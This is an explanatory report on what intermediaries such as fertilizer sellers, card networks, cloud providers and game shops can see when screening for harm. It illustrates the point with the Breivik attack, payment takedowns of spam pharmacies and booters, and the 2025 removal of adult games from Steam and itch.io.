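# What Control Points Can See: Oversight Through Payments, Chip Exports, Cloud Computing and AI Services

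## What a control point sees and where harm can lie

A control point, also called a chokepoint, is a place that many activities must pass through and where someone can watch or block them. Card networks are control points for online trade. Chip exporters, cloud companies and AI providers are control points for building and using AI. Governments and campaigners ask such companies to prevent harm because pressing a few intermediaries is easier than finding many wrongdoers one by one. But an intermediary sees only part of the activity that passes through it, and the harm may be in the part it doesn't see.

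A harmful purchase can look the same to a seller as an ordinary one. In spring 2011 the Norwegian farm supplier Felleskjøpet Agri sold six tonnes of fertilizer to a business called Breivik Geofarm. DW's *Norway attacker* (2011) quotes the supplier's spokesperson calling this "a small, normal order". Growers routinely buy fertilizer at that time of year, the supplier added in Deccan Herald's *Norway suspect bought six tonnes*. A vegetable grower in the next valley could have ordered the same amount of the same product that month and spread it on a field. Breivik Geofarm's owner, Anders Behring Breivik, used his order to build a bomb, which he set off outside the government offices in Oslo on 22 July before opening fire on a youth camp on the island of Utøya. The attacks killed 77 people, according to the English summary of the report by the 22 July Commission, Norway's official inquiry.

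The visible features of the sale, meaning those the control point could observe, were the buyer's business, the product, the weight and the date. The supplier could not see the end use, which is what a product or service is used for after it is supplied. Instead it had a proxy, a visible feature that stands in for a harm nobody can observe directly. Farms mostly put fertilizer on fields, so an order from a farm looked safe. Breivik knew this when he founded the firm in 2009, and he explained in a manifesto cited by News in English (2011) that it was there "to create a credible cover" for buying the materials.

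More paperwork would probably not have helped. A know-your-customer (KYC) check is a duty to establish who a customer is and, often, who owns or controls it. Such a check would have correctly shown that Anders Behring Breivik owned Breivik Geofarm, but the police had no record of him in any extremist group. The supplier could also have demanded a certification, but Breivik had already invented a farm and would have signed a false one. A certification is a signed statement about identity or end use that the control point relies on and may be unable to check.

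### Four places where harm can lie

Sometimes the harm lies in who is party to a transaction. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) points out that when the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, many of the penalties applied to foreign firms with no presence in the United States. To enforce a ban on dealing with a named company, a bank needs to know who is at the other end of a payment, but hardly needs to know what the payment buys. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks suit this kind of harm. People who evade them usually use front companies or borrowed names.

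Harm can also lie in the item. A counterfeit pill is harmful whoever orders it, so a carrier that can recognise the pill doesn't need to work out what the customer intends. However, the carrier will not recognise a good counterfeit.

Quantity matters when a small amount is harmless but a large amount is not. Rule-makers like limits on quantity because amounts are easy to measure, but buyers can easily split a purchase among several shops or names. Suppliers of computing power already measure how much each customer uses so they can bill for it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) argues that cloud companies can already use non-confidential information to learn how much computing a job has consumed and what type of job it is, such as training a large AI model or running a finished one. This information doesn't establish what the model is for.

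The last place harm can lie is in content or purpose. Content-dependent harm depends on what something says, what it is for or what it is combined with. Defamation is an old example. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain observes in *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (2006) that operators of online bulletin boards who had to keep out defamation would need to know the varied material on their systems well enough to judge whether it was true. They could not judge that from a count of messages or a list of customers.

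Harm is even harder to detect when it comes from combining things that look harmless separately. Ammonium nitrate is a fertilizer and diesel is a tractor fuel, but mixed together they make an explosive. If a farm supplier sells one and a filling station sells the other, an inspector could examine either sale closely and find nothing wrong. Only someone who sees both sales and connects them can detect the danger. A series of questions to an AI model can likewise be harmful together even if each one is innocent.

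The party, item and quantity in Breivik's order were unremarkable, and the harm lay entirely in its purpose. In practice the categories are connected, because people use the visible ones as evidence about purpose. An order of sixty tonnes for a small garden would have been suspicious, though there is nothing wrong with that quantity in itself.

### What the best possible rule can do

A small model makes the limit exact. Let *x* stand for everything the control point sees about a case, and *z* for everything relevant that it does not see. Whether the case is harmful depends on both. A rule for blocking, however clever, can use only *x*. So two cases with the same *x* get the same treatment, even if *z* makes one of them a vegetable garden and the other a bomb. (The control point could toss a coin between them, but then both face the same odds.)

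At most, a rule can use the probability of harm given what is visible, written P(harm | *x*). Suppose a company has the staff to stop 100 orders a week. If it stops an order with a 1% chance of being harmful and lets through one with a 3% chance, it would do better to stop the second instead. Once it has made every such swap, it is stopping the 100 orders with the highest probability of harm. Ranking orders this way is the best possible rule when all harms are equally bad. When they are not, the company should rank orders by expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the damage. Better software or staff can bring a rule closer to this ranking, but they cannot separate cases that look the same.

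A ranking does not settle where to draw the line. When an *x* fits both harmless and harmful cases, the options are to let the cases through, block the whole class, or obtain more information.

Blocking a case is worthwhile when P(harm | *x*) is greater than C / (C + L), where L is the loss from letting a harmful case through and C is the loss from blocking a harmless one. If L is 1,000 times C, the threshold is about 0.1%, and the control point should refuse a group of customers even if 998 in 1,000 are innocent. If only one six-tonne order in 100,000 went to a bomb-maker (an invented figure), refusing them all would make sense only if one bomb were worse than leaving 99,999 farmers without fertilizer. People can reasonably disagree about how to weigh these harms. The company that sets the threshold seldom bears either loss in full, because wrongful refusals hurt customers and missed cases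 hurt the public. Its threshold may therefore be far from the one that would be best for everybody.

Obtaining more information moves part of *z* into *x*. The supplier might visit the farm or exchange information with sellers of other chemicals. This is the only response that can treat the grower and the bomber differently, but it takes time and money and reduces privacy. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls balancing confidentiality against risk reduction a critical challenge as cloud companies take on more of this work.

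Looking harder can also increase a company's legal risk. Zittrain recounts two American court cases about defamatory posts. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor, like a bookseller, and CompuServe won. In 1995 another court held its rival Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because Prodigy had undertaken to screen what its users posted. Trying to see more had left Prodigy worse off than CompuServe, and the court acknowledged that Prodigy might want to become more passive to avoid liability. Congress soon overrode the Prodigy decision by statute.

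### When people adapt to the proxy

So far the model has treated *x* as given, but people who know the rule can change *x*. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how governments came to see their subjects. Scott calls the premodern state "partially blind" because it knew little about who its people were, where they lived or what they owned. Permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers made society legible, Scott's word for arranging things so that an official at the centre can read them. He compares the resulting records to "abridged maps", which show only what interests the official observer.

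*The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott's essay for Cato Unbound, describes how a proxy went wrong in the French tax on windows and doors. The number of openings in a house was a good guide to its size, and an assessor could count them while walking past. Country people then built and renovated houses with as few openings as possible. The state could recover the lost revenue by raising the rate per opening, but the dark, airless houses harmed rural health for more than a century.

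In the model, the tax weakened the link between *x* and what it stood for. Breivik did so more deliberately with his farm, choosing his visible features to match those of harmless buyers. A control point's estimate of P(harm | *x*) from last year's cases may therefore be out of date as soon as wrongdoers learn which features count.

Officials can also change the world to fit what they measure. Foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony first recorded forests only by their timber yield, then replanted them in straight rows of a single species, which were easier to count. Yields were good for nearly a century, but then the soil became depleted and the uniform stands fell easily to disease and storms. A company that requires customers to prove their identity before it serves them does something similar, and this affects people whose lives do not fit the form. Seeing too little also has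 risks. The economist Brad DeLong argues in his reply to Scott in Cato Unbound that a state cannot protect people from local disorder in places it cannot see.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate test can raise mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. A false alarm is a harmless activity that someone flags or blocks as harmful, and the base rate is the share of all activity that is harmful. Engineers call a test a classifier when it is a program that sorts requests or outputs into categories such as allowed and disallowed. Suppose 1,000,000 transactions pass through a control point and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. A test that catches 99% of the harmful transactions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest raises 99 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about 1% of its 10,098 alarms are correct.

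Now keep the same test and raise the base rate to 10%.

| Out of 1,000,000 transactions | Base rate 0.01% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful transactions | 100 | 100,000 |
| True alarms | 99 | 99,000 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,000 |
| Harmful transactions missed | 1 | 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 1% | about 92% |

The test is the same in the right-hand column, but harm is more common there. A regulator can therefore learn very little from "99% accurate" without the base rate, which nobody knows for many serious harms. For even half the alarms to be right at a base rate of 0.01%, the test would have to flag only about one harmless transaction in 10,000, a hundredth of the share it flags now.

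The 1% test is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance that a transaction is harmful from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. That is a good reason to review the transaction, though a poor reason to close the account. If a second test is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, it leaves about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones, so nearly half are right. A second reviewer who studies the same *x* will tend to make the same mistakes, so the second review helps only if it adds new information about *z*.

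Norway's security service, the PST, received roughly this kind of alert four months before Breivik's attacks. He had paid 120 kroner, about 15 euros, to a Polish business that was under surveillance because it also sold other chemical products. His name reached the PST in March 2011 on a list of 50 to 60, its head said in Naharnet's *Police: Norway Suspect Raised Alarm Bells in March*. If he was the only bomber on the list, about 2% of the names belonged to bombers. The PST compared the names with its other intelligence and found nothing on him. The service explained in CP24's *Norwegian killer was flagged in bomb operation* that the purchase was legal and that it had too little information to investigate further.

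Whether the PST should have done more is still arguable. Its head said the service had no right to put people on its register "just like that". The 22 July Commission found that the rules did allow the PST to register the tip, and that with better ways of working it could have become aware of Breivik before the attacks. But the Commission had no grounds for saying that the service could and should have averted them. It was much firmer about the government offices, where the authorities could have prevented the bombing by carrying out security measures they had already adopted. A barrier against car bombs does not depend on information about the driver.

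### Whom to ask, and for what

The standard framework for deciding when an intermediary should have to act comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. He was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. He set four conditions, which Zittrain reproduces. The misconduct must be serious and something practicable penalties cannot deter. Gatekeepers' private incentives to prevent it must be missing or inadequate. They must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives wrongdoers have in the market. And legal rules must be able to induce them to detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent third parties.

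The fertilizer supplier easily meets the first two conditions, because prison does not deter a man planning a massacre and a shop has little commercial reason to question farmers. It fails the other two, because it could not tell Breivik from a real farmer at a reasonable cost, and if it had refused him, he could have tried another shop. When blocked activity moves to another route like this, it is called displacement.

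Kraakman's classification of gatekeepers by role fits the model well. Bouncers turn people away on simple grounds, so they need to see only a few features. Chaperones have a long, close relationship with a client and can follow what the client is doing, so they see a good part of *z*. Whistleblowers report what they detect to the authorities. Problems arise when a law requires a company to judge clients as a chaperone would, but the company can see only the few features available to a bouncer.

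Later critics doubt that the conditions can often be shown to hold. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017), an essay on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, argues that gatekeeper liability is justified only where, combined with the liability of individuals and firms, it deters wrongdoing at lower cost than the alternatives. That depends on many complex conditions that are hard to establish. The objection is fair, but it is weaker where wrongdoers cannot be held directly liable because they are anonymous or abroad.

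The political scientists Farrell and Newman add a distinction between watching and blocking in their work on states that have power over the hubs of global networks. When a state draws information from a hub, they call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. When a state limits or penalises others' use of the hub, they call this the chokepoint effect. A state may be able to do one without the other. The United States and its allies, as long as they agreed, could do both through SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other payment instructions. The United States could watch internet communications without its allies' consent, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that other states be cut off. European privacy laws made it harder for European governments to watch.

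Refusal by a hub like SWIFT also hurts more than refusal by a fertilizer shop, because the excluded party has almost nowhere else to go. SWIFT carried messages for about 500 firms in 1977 and for some 11,000 financial institutions by 2016, and each bank that joined gave the others more reason to stay. Farrell and Newman note that goods with many suppliers and no shared network are unlikely to work like this. Fertilizer is one such good, but an online shop that sells to strangers has only a few ways to take their money.

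## Cutting off payments to sellers of counterfeit drugs and software

Spam email advertising cheap Viagra and fake Rolexes exists because some people buy them. Around 2010, most of these buyers paid by card. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that card networks carried more than 95% of revenue at one large online pharmacy. The shops, servers and suppliers were scattered over many countries, but nearly all the money came through Visa and Mastercard. When brand owners began to use that control point against the sellers, it worked better than almost anything else tried against spam.

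### Who sees what in a card payment

A card payment involves at least five parties. The buyer has a card from an issuing bank. The merchant has an account at an acquiring bank, which collects card payments on its behalf. A network such as Visa connects the two banks and sets rules for both. When the buyer types a card number into a website, the merchant sends it to the acquiring bank with the price. The acquiring bank asks the issuing bank, over the network, to authorise that amount, and the issuing bank puts a hold on the money if it agrees. The money moves later, often after about a day, when the banks settle a batch of transactions.

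The issuing bank has little information when it decides whether to approve a payment. It sees which bank is requesting the payment, the country, the amount, whether the buyer can pay, and a merchant category code, a number for the merchant's line of business (5912 means drug stores and pharmacies). It does not see what is being bought. The acquiring bank knows more about the merchant, because it must vet the business before opening an account and bears the loss if buyers dispute their charges after the merchant has vanished. But the company it vetted may not be the one making the sales, as *Distance from the Truth* (2026) points out. The category code is also often based on what the merchant reports, and *Merchant Category Identification Using Credit Card Transactions* (2020) describes how a risky business can register under a safer category.

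Acquiring banks charge for this uncertainty. McCoy and colleagues put the fee at under 2% of each sale for a low-risk shop and 10% or more for a high-risk seller such as an online pharmacy. The bank or its agent also commonly holds back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months to cover disputed charges and fines. A seller who loses the account can lose all the money held back.

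### Following spam to the bank

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) set out to find which suppliers the spam trade most depended on. From August to October 2010 they gathered nearly a billion web links from spam. They got some from anti-spam companies and others by running spam-sending programs they had captured. Their software visited the sites as a customer's browser would and grouped shops whose pages were nearly the same. They traced 69,002 domain names selling pills, replica luxury goods or software to just 45 businesses. Most were affiliate programs, which run the shops, take the payments and pay independent spammers a commission, typically 30–50%, for each sale.

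A web crawler can find where a shop is hosted but not which bank handles its card payments, so the researchers had to buy from the shops. They attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, a new one each time, and arranged for the card issuer to give them its records. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases and settled 56, and the goods arrived for all but seven of the settled purchases. Each record identified the acquiring bank.

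In one example, a network of hijacked computers sent an advertisement for Viagra. The link used a Russian domain name, which was looked up through a server in China and led to a shop hosted in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, and the money went to Azerigazbank in Baku. Ten days later the order arrived from Chennai.

With so many countries involved, one might expect as much variety in the banks. Yet only 13 banks appeared in the 76 purchases, and three of them handled payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods. (That figure weights each program by how much spam advertised it, so it is not a share of sales. It also assumes that all of a program's shops used the same bank, which the test purchases bore out with two small exceptions.)

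Domain names and hosting were also concentrated, but less so. The bigger difference was how easily a seller could replace a supplier. The table gives the figures from Levchenko and colleagues.

| What the seller needs | Largest supplier's share of spam-advertised domains | Alternatives | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | almost 40% (NauNet, Russia) | roughly 900 accredited registrars | often under $1 a name in bulk |
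| Web hosting | over 10% (Evolva Telecom, Romania) | thousands of companies, millions of hijacked computers | on demand, from about $30 a month |
| Card payments | over 60% (Azerigazbank, Azerbaijan) | few banks knowingly take high-risk sellers | days or weeks, plus fees and money held back |

NauNet could have suspended all its spam domains in an afternoon, but the sellers could have bought new ones the same day. Banks were harder to replace. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the main study and found that many programs still used the same bank. Almost all of those that had moved went to other banks already identified in the study, and only one new bank appeared.

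The researchers doubted that pressing the acquiring banks directly would work fast enough, especially where selling such goods might be legal. They suggested that American issuing banks refuse certain kinds of payment to a short list of foreign banks, and update the list with a few test purchases. Brand owners instead used the networks' contracts.

### Complaints and closed accounts

In late 2010 brand owners, payment companies and the White House official in charge of intellectual property enforcement agreed on a procedure. A brand owner buys its own product from a suspect shop and sends the evidence to the card network. The network traces the shop's acquiring bank and tells it to fix the problem or face fines. In June 2011 Visa also classed pharmacies as high-risk, raised its fines and listed counterfeit sales as an example of an illegal transaction.

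McCoy and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, were by then following 40 programs, 25 selling drugs and 15 selling software. Over two years they attempted 676 orders, and 429 went through. They also obtained the dates and targets of roughly 170 complaints, so they could compare accounts that drew complaints with accounts that did not. With a handful of exceptions, an account stopped appearing in their purchases within 30 days of a complaint.

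Drug and software sellers responded differently after one of their accounts went out of use. The table shows what happened the next time the researchers bought from the same program, with percentages calculated from the paper's counts.

| Next purchase | Drugs, no complaint (141 accounts) | Drugs, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
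| Went through a different bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

A complaint usually led to the seller losing its bank. Software sellers were also twice as likely to disappear after a complaint as without one, though this is based on only 16 accounts. Drug sellers were no more likely to disappear after a complaint, so for them the only penalty was having to move to another bank. The comparison is rough because accounts without a recorded complaint had also closed, possibly under other pressure.

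The paper has no figure for the sellers' total lost revenue, but it reports that a seller forced out of a bank probably forfeited the money held back there, in many cases more than $1 million, and lost sales while it looked for a new bank. In November 2011 a large software company began complaining about every program that sold its products and about each new account they opened. The program OEMPay soon told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing until it found another. A member of a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later someone on the forum reported that every such program had closed. That was a slight exaggeration, but McCoy and colleagues also write of the "decimation" of counterfeit software sales by card.

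### Why a purchase was enough

A single test purchase can establish a violation because the violation is the sale itself. The brand owner knows which shops it has authorised, so an order from any other shop is enough, regardless of who usually buys there or why. By contrast, the farm supplier that sold fertilizer to Breivik could not have learned from his order what it was for. A test purchase also connects the website to a bank account, which can't be done from the shop's pages or the payment data alone.

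The method also avoids the many false alarms that come from screening for something rare. The buyers started with shops that openly advertised the goods, where the base rate was very high, and worked back to the accounts, so nobody had to search millions of card payments for the few that bought counterfeits.

A complaint required a purchase of only a few tens of dollars, but it could cost the seller weeks of sales and the money held back. Few banks would take such a client, and even fewer would if they were sure a determined complainant would follow. Fines gave the acquiring bank its own reason to act, even where the police had no interest in the case. Persistence seems to have mattered as much as any of these factors. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the software campaign succeeded because it covered all the programs and pursued each new account, whereas the drug companies' complaints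 were less complete and their opponents richer.

But rogue pharmacies do more harm than infringing trademarks. Some drug sellers replaced Viagra with sildenafil, the same active ingredient without the brand name, and told their spammers that this would stop the complaints. The switch might remove the trademark violation, but a customer with a heart condition would still get the pills without seeing a doctor. Two programs that sold counterfeit software kept their banks in much the same way, by dropping the complaining company's products but still selling counterfeits of other companies' products.

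### How sellers tried to spot the buyers

Sellers had trouble detecting test purchases because an undercover buyer looks like any other customer. Fourteen drug programs telephoned buyers to check their orders. Others asked for a scan of a driving licence or card statement, and some refused cards from particular issuers, which forced the researchers to find several card suppliers. One program, Club-first, began to require a prescription from new customers, which it had never done before. Its operator had been complaining on a forum about test purchases.

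These checks produced false alarms, and the sellers lost sales as a result. After the program RxPayouts required photo identification from new customers, one of its affiliates reported that only about 10% of orders were being completed. A program could protect itself fully by refusing new customers, but repeat orders made up only around 30% of sales in the researchers' earlier work.

Sellers also hid from the banks what they were selling. In 2010 close to 90% of the drug purchases carried the correct category code, but miscoding became more common after Visa singled out the pharmacy codes as high-risk. Over the last eight months of the study almost half the drug purchases were miscoded, for instance as cosmetics or groceries, and in the final two months nearly 70% were. One software seller took payments through the account of a car rental agency in Spain. Such disguises mislead a bank that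 relies on the code, but a test purchase still reveals the account. They are also breaches in themselves, so a bank can close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

### Where the money went next

The usual objection to closing accounts is that sellers will find another way to be paid. McCoy and colleagues saw sellers try Western Union, electronic cheques, cash on delivery and Bitcoin. PayPal and Bitcoin reportedly failed for software sellers, but that was in 2012, when few shoppers had ever held a bitcoin.

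Better evidence comes from booters, websites that rent out denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim's site with traffic until it stops working. Most booters took payment through PayPal. *Stress Testing the Booters*, a 2015 paper, covers 23 of them whose accounts researchers began reporting to PayPal in 2014. The average life of an account then fell from slightly over a week to about three and a half days, and the share of time when customers could not pay by PayPal rose from 20% to 63%. Seven booters shut down, and most of the rest added or switched to other payment methods such as Bitcoin.

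Many of them also kept opening PayPal accounts, although they could lose the balance each time PayPal closed one. One booter used 11 accounts before the reports began and 22 afterwards. The paper argues that they would be unlikely to accept such losses if Bitcoin had served their customers as well as PayPal did.

The leaked records of vDOS, a large booter, support this. Brunt, Pandey and McCoy found in *Booted* that it had earned over $597,000 in two years. Its revenue peaked at more than $42,000 in the month before PayPal acted and had fallen to just over $20,000 by the last full month, according to a passage quoted by PYMNTS, a payments news site. Attacks fell 40%, from just under 100,000 a month at the peak to just under 60,000, according to another passage quoted in Krebs on Security (2017). Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that customers who had paid by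 regulated methods were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Some may have gone to rival booters instead, which vDOS's records would not show. But the researchers had posed as buyers at nearly a dozen booters to find their payment accounts, so many rivals faced the same problem.

Card processing became easier to buy. In a talk abstract, McCoy (2016) describes "rogue payment facilitators", middlemen who sell card processing designed to survive complaints to shops selling counterfeits. By then, he writes, the shops could not stay profitable without it. The shortage of willing banks had created a market for these middlemen. Newer payment apps give sellers other ways to take payment. *Processing for Pillz*, a newsletter's account of an American investigation, lists Venmo, Zelle and CashApp alongside cards at two unlicensed pharmacy sites.

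The illegal drug trade survived. Nearly all of the world's 35,000 online pharmacies operate illegally, according to a US Trade Representative report described in *US 'notorious markets' report warns of risks from online pharmacies* (Kurtenbach, 2025). The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA, 2024) warned of an increase in sites selling counterfeit pills made with fentanyl and methamphetamine. The number of sites is a poor guide to sales, however, because domain names are cheap. In *The Dark Prescription*, Chlumecký and Bever (2025) traced at least 5,000 pharmacy domains to what they believe is a single group, which took payments through only about 60 domains.

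Those sites still ask for card numbers, but they offer 10% off to anyone who pays in cryptocurrency. The discount suggests that many customers still prefer to pay by card, and it is about what a high-risk seller paid in card fees in 2012. The card form may also exist mainly to steal card details. Chlumecký and Bever used only test cards and completed no real purchase, so they could not tell whether any bank was processing the card payments.

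## Card networks and the removal of adult games from Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 campaigners asked payment companies to act against games about rape. Within two weeks Steam, Valve's large online shop for PC games, had stopped selling some of them, and itch.io, an open marketplace for independent games, had hidden all its adult titles. A test purchase can prove that a shop sells counterfeit Viagra, but buying one of these games does not settle whether it promotes rape, condemns it or tells a survivor's story.

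The campaign began with *No Mercy*, a pornographic game depicting rape and incest. itch.io banned it in April 2025, and its developers withdrew it from Steam under pressure. Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the objectification of women and the sexualisation of girls, then said it had found almost 500 other Steam games tagged with rape or incest. Its supporters emailed Steam's leadership, and from 26 May they sent 1,067 emails to payment companies. Neither Steam nor the payment companies acted, according to *Hundreds of Rape and Incest Games Removed from Steam*, an account by NCOSE, an American group that supported the campaign.

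A public letter worked much faster. On 11 July Collective Shout and its partners asked PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other companies to stop processing payments for platforms hosting games about rape, incest or child sexual abuse. Four days later Steam changed its rules, according to the timeline in 404 Media's *The Anti-Porn Crusade That Censored Steam and Itch.io Started 30 Years Ago*. GameGrin's *The Whole Story Behind a Change.org Petition Started Against Videogame Censorship* reproduces the new rule, which forbids content that "may violate the rules and standards set forth by Steam's payment processors", or those of the card networks and banks behind them. Valve told 404 Media that it was "retiring" games because losing its payment methods would stop customers from buying anything else on Steam. It did not answer when 404 Media asked where developers could read the processors' rules.

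On 23 July itch.io removed all adult games from its search and browsing pages, though people who already owned the games could still download them. It had given the creators no warning, and apologised for that in its post *Update on NSFW content* (2025). NSFW, short for "not safe for work", is a common label for sexual material.

Mastercard denied responsibility on 1 August in *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), which states that the company had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions on game platforms, and that it allows "all lawful purchases". Valve replied the same day, in a statement that GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025) prints in full. Valve said that it had asked to speak to Mastercard directly, but that Mastercard had communicated only with the processors and their acquiring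 banks. Valve also said that it had told the processors that its policy since 2018 had been to try to distribute legal games, and that they had rejected this and cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7.

Neither shop disclosed in its statements how many games it removed or hid. The technology news site Notebookcheck puts the figure for itch.io at over 20,000, or about 1% of itch.io's more than 2 million pages. PC Gamer journalist Ted Litchfield found 456 Steam entries that a tracking site had marked as removed or retired since the rule change. That total counts most of the offending games twice and includes demos, add-ons and some unrelated games, so the real number was well below the campaigners' figure of 500.

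### How a brand rule reached the shops

Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7 bars illegal transactions and any transaction that, "in the sole discretion of the Corporation, may damage the goodwill of the Corporation". PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down* quotes examples from the rule, including images of non-consensual sex and of the sexual exploitation of a minor.

Part of Mastercard's rule resembles American obscenity law. Under the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Miller v. California*, a work is obscene only if, among other things, it is patently offensive and, taken as a whole, lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A court has to look at the work to decide. Mastercard's rule covers products that are "patently offensive" and lack "serious artistic value", but it lets Mastercard decide which products those are and also covers anything else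 the company considers unacceptable. A lawful game can therefore break the rule, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to allow all lawful purchases.

Mastercard and Valve may both be telling the truth. Mastercard could have reminded acquiring banks of the rule without naming a game or demanding a removal. The banks, which face penalties if they ignore complaints, could have passed the warning to the processors, which could have passed it to Valve. In that case, Mastercard, the banks and the processors didn't need to look at a game before Valve began removing titles.

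At each step, companies lost little by being cautious. Suppose a shop earns $200 a year from one game and $2 million from its whole catalogue (both figures are invented). If a processor might cut off the shop because of that game, removing it makes commercial sense once the chance of being cut off exceeds 200 in 2,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. This is the threshold rule from the beginning of the report, but it counts only the shop's own losses instead of everyone's. It leaves out the income the developer may lose and the loss to players who value the game.

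Uncertainty about what Mastercard would reject can increase the number of games removed at each step of the payment chain. Suppose Mastercard would object to 100 games if it reviewed them. The bank does not know exactly which ones, so it objects to 200 to be safe. If the processor and the shop each double the number again, 800 games disappear. The real multipliers are unknown, and nobody has published the list of games that Mastercard would have refused. But banks face penalties for leaving too much up, and nothing in Valve's account suggests that anyone was penalized for removing too much.

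A card payment to Steam shows the shop and the amount but not the game, so a bank cannot block one game and allow another at the same price. Its only real sanction is to stop serving the shop altogether, which would also stop card sales of games it has no objection to. To avoid this, the shop has to work out which games to remove.

Steam and itch.io did this very differently because Valve knew more about what it sold. Valve approves every Steam product page before it appears, so it could pick out particular games. Anyone can publish on itch.io at any time, and the company did not trust its users' tags to identify the games at issue, so it hid all adult games and then reviewed them. It also feared losing PayPal, which it used to pay many of its creators, and said it was too small to push back much. Valve is far larger and its objections failed too, so size can't be the whole explanation.

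Processors have some choice in how they apply the networks' rules. Stripe, one of itch.io's two processors, said that its banking partners prevented it from supporting explicit content, according to the newsletter Law4Startups. But PC Gamer points out that Verotel and CCBill, which the International Game Developers Association (IGDA) had recommended to developers as alternatives, also accept major credit cards, so the networks evidently do not refuse all adult content. Much depends on how cautiously each bank or processor interprets the rules.

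Adult webcam and fan-subscription sites have been subject to these rules for longer. *Controlling the keys to the Golden City* (2026) draws on 16 expert interviews, fieldwork at three industry conferences and the companies' own rules. It found that Visa and Mastercard set the rules, processors enforce them and platforms put them into practice. The resulting limits go further than the law, which the study attributes to brand safety and commercial interests. It also criticises the lack of accountability to the industry or its workers. People in an industry have reasons to complain about those who restrict it, but Valve reported the same sequence, from card networks to processors to platforms, in the games industry.

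### What the tags could not show

Collective Shout said its evidence was extensive research by a team member with a Steam account, who had documented violent sexual torture and incestuous abuse in games. It said most of the material was too distressing to publish. 404 Media asked for the research and for the names of games other than *No Mercy*, but the group provided neither. The group also did not answer when asked whether its team had played the tagged games. When asked whether it had seen the material before signing the letter, NCOSE referred the question to Collective Shout.

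The figure of almost 500 games came from tags, and on Steam players assign the tags, sometimes as a joke or to harass a developer. A tag may therefore have nothing to do with the game. Even an accurate "rape" tag could apply both to a game in which the player commits a rape for pleasure and to a game in which the player lives with the memory of one. According to The Independent, the letter was unclear about which games it opposed, because it referred sometimes to games that "endorsed" sexual violence and sometimes to games that "featured" it. Tags can help to find games that feature sexual violence, but somebody has to play a game to judge whether it endorses that violence, and two careful players may still disagree.

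404 Media compares the episode with a panic in 1995. Marty Rimm, an engineering student at Carnegie Mellon University, claimed to have surveyed 917,410 sexually explicit items online, and *Time* magazine put the subject on its cover. Critics found that he had based his conclusions on 292,114 written descriptions of images, mostly from adult bulletin boards, and had examined very few of the images. People had often written the descriptions as jokes. By the time the criticism appeared, a senator had taken the magazine to a hearing on an internet censorship bill.

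Looking at the content directly does not remove the problem. *The definitional creep* (2025), a study that combines interviews, fieldwork and a survey of adult content creators, found that Visa and Mastercard, acting through processors, suppress kink in the name of consent and safety. A photograph of two people who agreed to a bondage scene may look just like a photograph of an assault, because the picture does not show whether they agreed. A company that wants to be certain of excluding images of assault therefore has to exclude some images of consenting adults.

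Gun sales are an easier case, but payment data shows too little even there. In 2022 the International Organization for Standardization approved a merchant category code for gun and ammunition shops. Supporters hoped it would help banks notice someone stockpiling weapons before a mass shooting. The code doesn't show what was bought, so an $800 payment to a gun shop may be for a rifle or for a gun safe. A rifle from a general sporting-goods store may appear under that store's code instead. The card networks paused their work on the code in 2023 after political opposition, and since then California has required it while several other states have restricted it. An itemised receipt would fill much of this gap, because a bank could tell a rifle from a safe. An itemised receipt from Steam would give a game's title, but someone would still have to interpret its content.

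### Should payment firms refuse lawful games?

Caitlin Roper, Collective Shout's campaigns manager, told TweakTown that "nobody has a human right to simulate and enact fantasies of rape". She considers losing access to such games on popular platforms a minor inconvenience and believes payment companies may decide what they want to support. NCOSE says the companies were profiting from games that endorse the abuse and torture of women and girls.

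This argument has considerable merit. A payment company earns money from each sale, and most people would accept that a business can turn down some lawful work it finds repugnant. The campaigners had also gone to Valve first. If Valve ignored them and the games were legal, the payment companies were an obvious place to go next. The argument doesn't depend on proving that a game causes violence, because a processor may simply not want to earn money from that game.

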